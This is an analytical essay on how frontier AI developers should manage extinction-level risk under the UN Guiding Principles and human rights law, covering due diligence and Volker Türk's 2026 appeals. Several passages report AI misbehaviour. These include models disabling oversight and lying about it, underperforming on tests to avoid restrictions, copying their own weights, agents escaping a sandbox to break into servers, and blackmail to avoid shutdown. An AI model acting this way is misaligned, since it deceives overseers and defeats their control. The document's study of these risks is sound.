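# How companies should manage extinction-level risks to human rights from advanced AI

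## Extinction-level risk from AI and the responsibilities of companies

Business and human rights is a field of law and policy concerned with what companies owe to the people their activities affect. Its central text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. AI safety is a more technical field, whose researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, at worst human extinction, and how to prevent it. Both fields are relevant to frontier AI developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The heads of some of these companies have said publicly that AI carries a risk of extinction.

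### Catastrophic, existential and extinction-level risk

Writers often interchange three overlapping terms for risks of very large harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that may fall far short of extinction, and laws and company policies set their own thresholds for it. An extinction-level risk could, at worst, kill all or nearly all people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

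An AI-assisted attack that shut down one country's power grid for a winter would be catastrophic, but the rest of the world would go on. If AI systems permanently took every important decision out of human hands but left people alive, the outcome would be existential but not extinction. All three terms describe how bad an outcome could be, not how likely it is. A company can face an extinction-level risk that it considers very unlikely and a catastrophic one that it expects within a few years.

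### How advanced AI might cause such harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Three of the dangers it examined could plausibly lead to catastrophe: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI systems.

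Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials and practical skill. General-purpose AI can supply much of the knowledge by giving instructions, troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures, and passing on some of the practical know-how that scientists usually acquire only in the laboratory. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Specialised biological models add the ability to design, and researchers have used one to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, although that virus infects bacteria, not people. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think these barriers remain serious for novices. Causing extinction would also be far harder than causing a deadly outbreak, because the pathogen would have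 to spread almost everywhere and kill almost everyone it reached. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so their harm depends on how much an attacker can deliver.

AI can help people attack computer networks by finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, leaving only the critical decisions to people. An attack of this kind on an energy grid or a payment system could cut off water, medicine and money for millions. Defenders can use the same abilities to repair weaknesses first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A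 cyberattack alone could cause a catastrophe but seems unlikely to cause extinction. These abilities may matter more for the third danger, because an AI system could use them to stop people from shutting it down.

Loss of control needs no human attacker. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Three conditions would have to hold together:

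- The systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as planning over long periods, hiding their actions from monitors and copying themselves to other machines.
- They would need a propensity to use those capabilities in ways that undermine human control.
- People would have to deploy them where they could do damage, for instance with access to cloud computing and permission to run code or move money.

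The propensity could come from a person who designed or instructed a system to escape control. Researchers worry more about misalignment, a tendency of a system to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. One cause is a badly chosen target. In one experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model can also learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

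The concern is that a much more capable system could acquire a goal in the same accidental way as in the harmless coin example, and that human correction would be an obstacle to that goal. Bengio and colleagues mention extinction in this context, as an outcome that some experts find plausible. They distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens.

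### From the 2023 statement to the evidence of 2026

The idea that AI could cause extinction reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside addressing dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, as they explained in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*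 (2023).

The sentence is so short that it leaves out how AI could cause extinction, how probable that is, and how governments and companies should divide the work of preventing it. It is only testimony about AI, but it is stronger evidence about developers, since it shows that by May 2023 the heads of at least two of them had publicly accepted that the risk deserved priority.

The International AI Safety Report gives a fuller account of the science. It came from a process that governments started at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and that Bengio chairs. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to a press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026), and covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio told Transformer in an interview at the time (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the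 preceding year, and that risk management was still progressing much more slowly than AI itself.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and developers have documented cases. But Bengio and colleagues could not establish how much AI had increased the number of attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks might also reflect better detection.

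The weapons risk from AI depends on how much it adds to what a person could do with an internet connection alone. Early studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that newer ones soon surpassed. One later study found that AI helped substantially. It measured performance on proxy tasks because law, treaties and caution rule out trials with real weapons. A typical proxy task is growing low-risk bacteria. In 2025, several developers had no definitive evidence that their models would help novices make such weapons, but their tests could not rule it out, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

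Most of the evidence on loss of control comes from laboratories. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. In at least one study, researchers presented a set of files to a model as its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on), and the model copied them to new servers. Researchers arranged all these situations, and the models often failed in basic ways or got caught. It is more troubling for companies that rely on testing that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

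Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of 2025 lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, lost track of long tasks and could not recover from simple errors, and no one had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from beginning to end. But according to CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, news emerged in July 2026 that OpenAI agents had escaped a supposedly controlled environment and broken into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The break-in was far less serious than a permanent loss of control, but companies can no longer rely on the failures of agents in 2025 to argue that AI systems lack the abilities to cause one.

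Nobody has worked out in detail how today's abilities would have to develop and combine to produce a loss of control, or at what point a model becomes dangerous enough to justify mandatory precautions. Some experts argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others disagree, including an Anthropic employee who, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The disagreement is about future systems and how people will use them, so experiments on present models can only partly resolve it.

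Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. Acting early may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. They describe it as a problem for policymakers, but a developer faces it sooner, each time it decides whether to train or release a more capable model.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Governments had already agreed on much of what can be expected of a company in that position, though they had other industries in mind. John Ruggie was the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on human rights and business from 2005 to 2011. His final report, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), set out 31 principles, which the Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental human rights body, endorsed on 16 June 2011.

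The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) rest on three pillars. The first is the duty of states to protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies. This duty already exists in international law. A state may breach it by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by private companies, though it is not responsible for every abuse they commit.

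The second pillar is the company's responsibility to respect human rights. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address harms in which it is involved. A company is involved if it causes or contributes to a harm, or if the harm is directly linked to its products or services through a business relationship. It can be involved by failing to act as well as by acting. The rights include, at a minimum, those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two international covenants that turned it into treaty law, as well as fundamental rights at work.

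Access to remedy is the third pillar. Remedy means putting a harm right through restoration, compensation, apology, sanctions or guarantees against repetition. States should provide courts and other complaint bodies, and companies should offer or join procedures that let affected people complain to them directly.

The Guiding Principles give states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility", and the different words mark a legal difference. The Council endorsed the Principles by resolution, so they do not bind states as a ratified treaty would, and their opening section rules out reading them as "creating new international law obligations". Whether a company is liable in court still depends mostly on national law. A company may therefore ignore the Principles without breaking any law, which is their most obvious weakness.

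Companies still have a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever their government does. The UN Guiding Principles describe this responsibility as a global standard of expected conduct that exists independently of a state's ability or willingness to meet its own obligations and goes beyond compliance with national law. If the standard depended on local law, it would lapse where weak or unwilling governments leave people without protection. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles unanimously, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights*, an extract from a guide to interpreting them, describes them as the standard of practice "now expected of all governments and businesses".

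### Due diligence in four steps

A company carries out its responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, an ongoing process of assessing its effects on people, acting on the findings, tracking the results and communicating them. This process addresses risks to other people, including those that would never cost the company money, whereas due diligence in a corporate takeover protects the buyer from a bad deal.

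If the owners of a textile factory plan to discharge dye waste into a river that a village drinks from, they should assess the danger before production begins. They should find out which chemicals will enter the water, who drinks it or fishes in it, and which households have no other source. They should consult the villagers directly, in the villagers' own language. If that is impossible, they should consult a reasonable alternative, such as independent experts or local civil society groups. They should repeat the assessment before any major change, such as introducing a new dye.

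Acting on the findings requires a budget, a person with authority, and decisions that change production. The factory itself would cause this pollution, so it must prevent it, perhaps by installing a treatment plant and keeping the dye line closed until the plant works. If the waste instead comes from an independent supplier of dyed cloth, the factory should use its leverage, which is its ability to change another party's harmful conduct. It might help to pay for filters or work with the supplier's other customers. If it has too little leverage and cannot gain more, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing how that would affect the people who depend on it.

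A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. The Guiding Principles define severity by how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and whether it can be put right (irremediability). Lead in the water can damage a child's brain for life, so it takes priority over a bad smell that bothers the whole village. Paying for a new school would not excuse either harm, because good works do not offset a failure to respect rights.

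Tracking means checking whether the treatment plant has made the water safe. The managers could regularly sample the river downstream and compare the results with complaints from the village. A record that the filters were serviced on schedule would not be enough. The managers should then communicate their findings in a form villagers can use and in enough detail for outsiders to judge the response. Where the risks are severe, the Principles call for formal public reporting, which independent verification can make more credible. If people have already fallen ill, the factory also has to provide or cooperate in a remedy, such as medical care, clean water and compensation.

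The example depends on people whom the company can find, consult and compensate. This is probably one reason why business and human rights developed separately from the study of extinction. Another is that the governments at Bletchley distinguished frontier safety from AI's broader effects on human rights, and Bengio and colleagues then concentrated on frontier safety and left the broader effects to other assessments. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, brought the two subjects together in an open letter. He warned of existential risks and, as The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reported, called on frontier developers to carry out human rights due diligence that incorporates agreed safety standards.

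## Whether human extinction is a human rights matter

Extinction would kill everyone who holds human rights, but lawyers who want to bring the risk of extinction from AI within human rights law have to extend that law in several directions, some more convincingly than others. Human rights law mostly deals with wrongs that governments have done to particular people, whereas this risk threatens everybody at once, comes mainly from private companies, and may never materialise.

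### The argument from the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might end humanity. All three teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Druzin signed the 2023 extinction statement. Their argument has four steps:

1. The right to life obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them.
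2. This duty covers foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
3. Scientific uncertainty about a grave threat does not suspend the duty.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

States have a well-established duty to protect life under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, published its current reading of the article in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. The Committee says a state must not kill arbitrarily and must also "exercise due diligence" to protect people from killers who do not act for the state. It mentions private hospitals, transport companies and security firms among those a state has to supervise. The Committee's general comments do not bind states as the Covenant itself does, but they carry considerable weight.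 The argument depends on this duty to protect because the ban on arbitrary killing applies only to agents of the state, and private companies train most frontier models.

The Committee extends the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" that can cause loss of life, and holds that a state can violate the duty even if nobody dies. The threat need not come from a human being. As Druzin and colleagues point out, the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so it should not matter whether a rogue AI system counts as anyone's agent. The Committee also expects states to control companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on lives abroad, which would include an American developer whose model helped someone poison a water supply in Kenya.

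This body of law has also dealt with death on an enormous scale. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 14* (1984) was about nuclear weapons and the right to life. In the comment that replaced it, the Committee describes the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction as incompatible with respect for that right, and asks states to plan for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. The Committee also addresses a narrow kind of AI, autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment. In its view, nobody should develop them until someone has established that their use would conform with the right to life.

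Whether extinction from AI is "reasonably foreseeable" is much harder to settle. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, as well as how likely it is. They attribute a further test to the Committee, a "real risk of irreparable harm", but that phrase does not appear in the comment's 70 paragraphs, so the argument has to rely on foreseeability.

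Some older cases from the European Court of Human Rights count against treating extinction risk as a human rights matter. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* the Court limited the duty to protect life to cases where the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* people living near a power station lost because they had not shown that renewing its licence put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. The risk of losing control of a future AI system would fail both tests.

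Druzin and colleagues reply by citing later cases on dangerous activities, such as running a waste-collection site or a reservoir near people's homes, in which the Court found a duty to protect life while the danger was only potential. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, although it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. These cases show that a threat need not be imminent, but they are weaker support for a threat that nobody can yet describe in detail. Engineers know how a reservoir floods a village, whereas researchers still disagree about how, or whether, AI systems could permanently escape human control.

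### Precaution under uncertainty

Druzin and colleagues turn to the precautionary principle from environmental law to close this gap. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," a representative of small island states had argued more bluntly in climate negotiations the year before.

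Courts have since given the principle some legal force. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has linked precaution to the right to life where environmental damage could be serious and irreversible. Druzin and colleagues conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law and applies to AI as it does to pollution.

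The use of the precautionary principle is the weakest part of the argument, and the paper's footnotes contain much of the evidence against it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 does little to settle the matter, since it mentions the precautionary approach only once, at the end of a list of environmental duties. The principle has spread to public health and food safety, so extending it to AI is reasonable, but no court has done so.

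It is also unclear whether precaution obliges a state to act or merely permits it to, but the case for permission is much stronger. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. By the same reasoning, a government could restrict AI development because of extinction risk even if most scientists dismissed the danger. But a government that chose to wait would also be within its rights.

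Even if every step of the argument holds, the resulting duty is moderate. States must take reasonable measures that do not burden them disproportionately, and they have some freedom to choose which. For dangerous activities, the European Court has asked for rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues do not specify what the rules for AI should contain. Under their argument, a government that ignored the risk of extinction altogether would breach its duty, but the duty would not by itself require a ban on frontier AI.

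### From states to companies

Druzin and colleagues concede that international human rights law does not oblige developers to take precautions against extinction, because human rights treaties bind states. The treaties apply to companies only through national law, so they impose no duties on companies that a government should have regulated but did not.

The responsibility to respect human rights has no such gap. It does not depend on what governments do, and it extends to the right to life. The argument is in some ways simpler for a developer than for a state, because the developer's own product might kill people, and the ordinary responsibility not to harm people covers that. Druzin and colleagues need a positive duty to protect because a state has to answer for failing to stop someone else.

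Foreseeability is easier to show as well, because after the 2023 statement OpenAI and Google DeepMind can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Druzin and colleagues argue that a designer who knows that the effects are unpredictable and the risk is grave, but carries on anyway, should bear more responsibility. Their argument counts against a developer who says in its defence that it cannot predict what a complex system will do.

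However, the corporate responsibility to respect human rights is a weaker basis for obligations than the argument for states. It is not legally binding, as Druzin and colleagues object, and the Guiding Principles do not settle what a company owes people when experts disagree about whether a harm is possible.

Druzin and colleagues propose filling that gap by shifting the burden of proof, so that no AI product could reach the market until its potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence, were fully understood. They borrow the reasoning from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 International Court of Justice case on nuclear tests. He argued that the party creating a danger usually holds most of the information about it, and so should have to show that its activity is safe. This reasoning fits AI well, because developers know far more about their unreleased models than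 anyone else does. But in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills, the same Court declined to read a reversed burden of proof into the precautionary approach, and Druzin and colleagues admit that the idea does not yet have enough international support. A developer could adopt it voluntarily, but at present no one can require it to.

### What rights add to a count of expected deaths

A company could take extinction seriously without mentioning human rights. It could estimate the probability that a system kills everyone and multiply it by the number of people alive to get the expected number of deaths. With eight billion people and a probability of one in 10,000, that is 800,000 deaths. If the company expected the same system to save a million lives through new medicines, the calculation would support releasing it, with a net gain of 200,000 lives.

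Adding up expected deaths shows how large the problem is, but it treats lives as interchangeable and leaves out who bears the risk, who gains, and who is responsible for the decision. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot faces the same chance of death as the company's largest shareholder, for a far smaller share of the benefit. Every human being has a right to life, so she has a claim of her own, and somebody else's recovery from cancer does not offset her death. She holds that claim against the government that regulates the company, which owes her protection, and against the company itself, which should respect her life and be able to explain what it has done to avoid ending it.

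Human rights also limit trading some people's lives for other people's benefit. The UN Human Rights Committee permits the intentional taking of life only where it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. For deaths that nobody intends, the Committee considers whether the deprivation of life was "arbitrary". That depends on injustice, unpredictability and lack of due process, and on whether the act was reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Druzin and colleagues infer that no goal could justify developing AI if the result were human extinction.

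They are surely right about the result, but a developer chooses to run some risk of extinction, not to cause it, and a tiny risk of a terrible outcome can be acceptable even if the outcome never could be. States allow road traffic and new medicines, both of which kill people. The Committee asks states to deal with pervasive traffic accidents, and to make sure that protocols for administering new drugs have a basis in law and effective safeguards against arbitrary deaths, but it does not ask them to abolish either one. The right to life also gives reasons to develop AI, since the Committee expects states to act against malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS, and UNESCO has encouraged them to use AI to improve health and protect life.

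Human rights do not make every risk of extinction intolerable, and a company still needs numbers to judge whether a risk is proportionate. But they do not allow a developer to decide alone that the gains to its customers justify a danger to everybody, with no safeguards that anyone outside the company has approved.

### Victims who cannot claim

Victims of human rights violations, or at least their relatives, can normally complain to a court. After human extinction, no one would be left to bring a complaint or hear it, so a law built around victims might seem to be of no use against this risk.

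The people at risk are alive now, and a state can violate their right to life before anyone dies. The UN Human Rights Committee requires an investigation when someone's use of potentially lethal force creates a serious risk of death, even if nobody dies. The practical difficulty is that eight billion people could bring the same claim, and courts usually want applicants to show that a danger affects them in particular, as people living near a Swiss power station found. A company that pollutes a river can pay for the damage, however inadequately, but nobody would be left to compensate after extinction, so companies can only act beforehand to prevent it.

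A harder question is whether people who are not yet born have rights. If a disaster killed 99 of every 100 people, about 80 million would survive, and their descendants might rebuild. If it killed everyone, the death toll would be only about 1% higher, but there would be no descendants. Many writers on existential risk think this makes the second disaster far worse than the first. Human rights could support that view only if the people who would never be born had rights.

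In *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023) maintain that future generations have rights, and that states can violate these rights by developing or using AI systems that threaten their full enjoyment. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a dangerous activity, and would make it heavier as the threat becomes larger and harder to reverse. They reject valuing future lives less than present ones, and say businesses should include future generations in human rights due diligence.

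Human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles, which Maastricht University describes as an expert opinion. The Principles are not a treaty and do not bind states. Several of the drafters defend their legal basis in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025). They argue that no human rights treaty limits rights to people alive today, that the UN Charter promises to save "succeeding generations" from war, and that the drafters of the Universal Declaration had future generations in mind. These points show that governments cared about future generations but do not establish that those generations have legal rights. The Covenant obliges each state to secure rights for people within its territory or subject to its jurisdiction, which is hard to apply to people who do not yet exist.

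Another objection, a philosophical one, is that nobody can identify the future people in question. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem strengthens this objection. Our choices affect who is born, so a future person may owe her existence to the policy that harms her. Basson and colleagues answer that duties can be owed to a class of people. We do not know who will live in Mumbai at the end of 2180, but if we can foresee that present conduct will deny those residents their basic rights, we are obliged not to engage in it.

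This is a good answer if Mumbai is poisoned or under water in 2180, but not if it is empty because humans are extinct. Liebenberg and colleagues define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", and extinction would prevent later generations from existing. If an engineered disease killed everyone in 2060, a girl born in 2040 would be among its victims, and the Principles would protect her against decisions that a developer takes today. A girl who would otherwise have been born in 2080 falls outside the definition because she never lives. The drafters were certainly worried about conduct that could ruin the Earth's ability to sustain human life, but their text protects people who will be born and does not give anyone a right to be born.

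For most purposes, companies don't need to settle this dispute. The right to life of people alive today, and of children who will be born in the next few decades, is reason enough to treat extinction as a human rights matter. Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than a disaster with a few million survivors may well be right, but has to argue for that on grounds other than human rights.

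### Probabilities and violations

Another objection is that human rights work well for judging definite violations but poorly for judging probabilities. A judge can establish that the police shot a demonstrator, but not that a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of contributing to extinction.

Human rights bodies regularly judge risks. A state may not deport someone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that the person faces a real risk of being killed. Deciding such a case requires predicting what people in another country will do. However, the UN Human Rights Committee says that the risk must be personal, and that general conditions in the country are enough only in the most extreme cases. Extinction differs from the risks courts are used to judging because it would affect everyone rather than single somebody out.

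The tests also set their thresholds in words, such as "real", "plausible" and "reasonably foreseeable", rather than numbers. A developer cannot use them to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is too high, or which of two safeguards reduces the risk more, and needs methods from engineering and statistics to do so. Human rights standards can still determine to whom the company owes the assessment and what it must do with the results.

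In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Jean Linis-Dinco thinks that talking about human rights violations as probabilities is itself the danger. She advises the Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation that works across Southeast Asia, and was responding to guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose standards for companies draw on human rights. The foundation objects to classifying violations as risks at all, because they then become "probabilities that can be managed, mitigated or even worse, accepted" for the sake of a better future.

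Linis-Dinco points to data labellers in countries such as the Philippines, who earn between one and three dollars an hour processing graphic violence to prepare material for AI systems, often without psychological support or a safe way to complain. She also points to miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who dig the cobalt used in the industry's chips. It would be wrong to call the harm to these workers a risk, since it has already happened. Linis-Dinco also notes that the guidance opens by promising companies a competitive advantage, which suggests to her that people appear in it mainly as a reputational threat.

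Part of the reply is that, under the Guiding Principles, a company should prevent potential harms and remedy actual ones. A company that treats the labellers' trauma as a risk to monitor has misapplied the Principles, and Linis-Dinco is right to object. But extinction can only be discussed as a risk, because it has not happened and nobody would be left to record it as a violation if it did.

Her complaint is still a warning to developers who publish estimates of catastrophe. Once a company announces that a danger is below one per cent, the figure can start to sound like permission to impose that danger on people, although none of them has agreed to it.

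### Present harms and extinction

Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman, two Amnesty International staff members, responded to the 2023 extinction statement with an opinion piece, Amnesty International's *Global*. They saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement, because some signatories were warning about the end of civilisation while running the companies that built the technology and had the power to make it safe. The piece cites Meta's role in the 2017 ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the use of spyware against journalists as harms that followed when companies released new technology without seriously considering its consequences. It also says that early versions of ChatGPT had suggested that Indigenous women were worth less than other people.

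Campbell and Kleinman demanded that developers begin human rights due diligence at once and involve marginalised communities in designing their products. They did not claim that the fear of extinction was unfounded or a distraction. Others have drawn a harsher conclusion from the same irony. They argue that talk of extinction suits the companies because it makes their products sound immensely powerful and moves the discussion from people who can complain today, such as a labeller in Manila who wants higher pay and a counsellor, to a disaster that may never come.

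The charge has some force as a criticism of motives, but a warning can be correct even when it is convenient for the person who gives it. There is little evidence on whether concern about extinction has crowded out other concerns. Druzin and colleagues make the opposite complaint about lawmakers. They surveyed AI regulation in 2025 and found rules on privacy, discrimination and consumer safety, but almost nothing on extinction. This counts against the claim that extinction had taken over the legislative agenda, although it doesn't show what developers talk about and spend their money on.

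A company can address present harms and extinction risks within the same moral system. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it insults Indigenous women and whether it helps people make pathogens, and can withhold it if it does either. The same monitoring can detect both a stalker and someone planning a poisoning. Protections for staff who report falsified safety tests can also cover those who report mistreatment of contractors. Amnesty International called for this process in 2023, mainly to address present harms, and companies can apply it unchanged to extinction risks.

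Preventing extinction and protecting data labellers can compete for a company's resources. They need different experts, and a company with too few people has to decide what to do first. Since nothing is more severe than extinction, a developer that always put the most severe harms first might never get to its labellers' problems. But putting the most severe harms first is a rule for companies that cannot deal with everything at once, and a developer that can afford to train a frontier model would find it hard to explain why it cannot also pay for a counsellor for its labellers. Its work against extinction would not excuse the neglect either, just as building a school would not excuse a textile factory for putting lead in the river.

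## What UN and OECD standards ask of AI developers

The UN Guiding Principles date from 2011 and do not mention AI, so a developer that accepts its responsibility to respect human rights must work out what that means for a frontier model. In 2026 it could turn to a speech and an open letter by Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, to a report from his office, and to OECD guidance for companies. Türk addresses existential risk most directly, but the Guiding Principles are still the best starting point for dividing the work among the several companies behind a single AI product.

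### Türk's speech and letter

Türk opened the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 with a speech, *HRC 63* (Türk, 2026), that was mostly about war, repression and poverty. He also said he shared the concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He considered an AI system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to stop them turning it off. He wanted "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late, and promised to write to AI companies within days about the steps they could take themselves. At a minimum, he said, the countries that host these companies or belong to their supply chains should agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and much closer cooperation on security within the industry.

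In a February interview with UN News (2026), UN rights chief Volker Turk compared AI tools with medicines, which companies may have to test for a long time before selling them. He wanted companies to assess a tool's effects on human rights when they design, launch and market it. He was concerned about vulnerable groups and minorities, whom developers often leave out. In his September speech he added the survival of humanity to these concerns, but did not explain how AI might threaten it. His office said the risks included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems (Farge, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, Reuters). Such disruptions could be catastrophic, but most of them would not be existential in the strict sense.

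The letter followed on 14 September under the title "To protect human rights now and into the future, we must govern AI urgently". Türk addressed it to states as well as companies. The Tribune gives the fullest account of what he wanted from the companies:

- They should work across the industry to strengthen existing controls, including automated monitoring of how models behave.
- They should share information about safeguards that work and lessons from safety incidents.
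- They should carry out human rights due diligence that incorporates agreed safety standards. The whole sector should apply those standards and keep improving them, with "internal independent monitoring" of the results.
- They should immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, until researchers have finished the work needed to make it safe.

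The request about due diligence matters most here because it combines expertise in human rights and technical safety. Under the Guiding Principles, a developer has to identify who might be harmed and act on what it finds, but the Principles contain no test for whether a model can help someone make a virus. A technical safety standard could provide one, though if developers write it alone, they may set it at a level they already meet.

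The limit on recursive self-improvement is much narrower than a moratorium on frontier AI, since a company could still train models with human researchers and sell the ones it has. It would also be hard to apply. An AI system that designs and runs training experiments with nobody checking them clearly falls under the limit. A programmer who asks a chatbot to find an error in training code is also using AI to build AI, but banning this would take away an ordinary tool and add very little safety. Developers would have to draw the line somewhere between the two cases, and they have a commercial interest in allowing more automation.

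Türk asked something different of states, above all the few that host the leading companies:

- They should require those companies to act responsibly, through mandatory due diligence among other things, and hold them accountable if they do not.
- They should have independent and technically competent people verify what AI agents can do, with access to models, documentation and testing environments.
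- They should make companies report serious incidents, and give an independent body the power to investigate immediately.
- They should deny AI systems legal personality, so that identifiable humans remain responsible for what AI agents do.

According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he also wanted China and the United States to align their approaches so that neither would attract developers by weakening its rules. For wider agreement, he pointed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027.

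A company cannot wait for governments to deal with the second list before acting on the first, because its responsibility does not depend on what they do. But Türk described the industry's self-regulation as an urgently needed first step that was "nowhere near sufficient". AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), published by The New Indian Express, quoted him lamenting that everyone is "almost entirely reliant" on a few powerful companies to make the right choices. His objection applies even to a company that makes good choices, since he wrote that no company should be able to decide by itself which risks the world must accept.

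Türk's letter contains more about catastrophe than his speech did. The Greek news site Insider.gr reported in *Έκκληση για επείγουσα δράση* his warning that whole populations could lose access to drinking water, heating and banking, and that AI is eroding the safeguards that protect people from weapons of mass destruction. He also wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". This use of "existential" is looser than the usual one in AI safety, since a risk to heating or privacy need not threaten humanity's survival. The letter does not specify whether Türk expects developers to treat a small chance of extinction differently from a larger chance of a long blackout.

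Türk has no power to make a developer do any of this. Two days before his letter, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for third-party evaluation of models, more coordination among companies and cooperation between governments. Global Issues reported that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei, and that Türk welcomed the proposal. Neither Global Issues nor The Tribune reports that any developer replied to Türk's letter. Agreeing with Amodei does not replace a reply, because a company could invite outside evaluators and coordinate with its rivals without carrying out human rights due diligence.

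### The OECD guidance and the UN office's work

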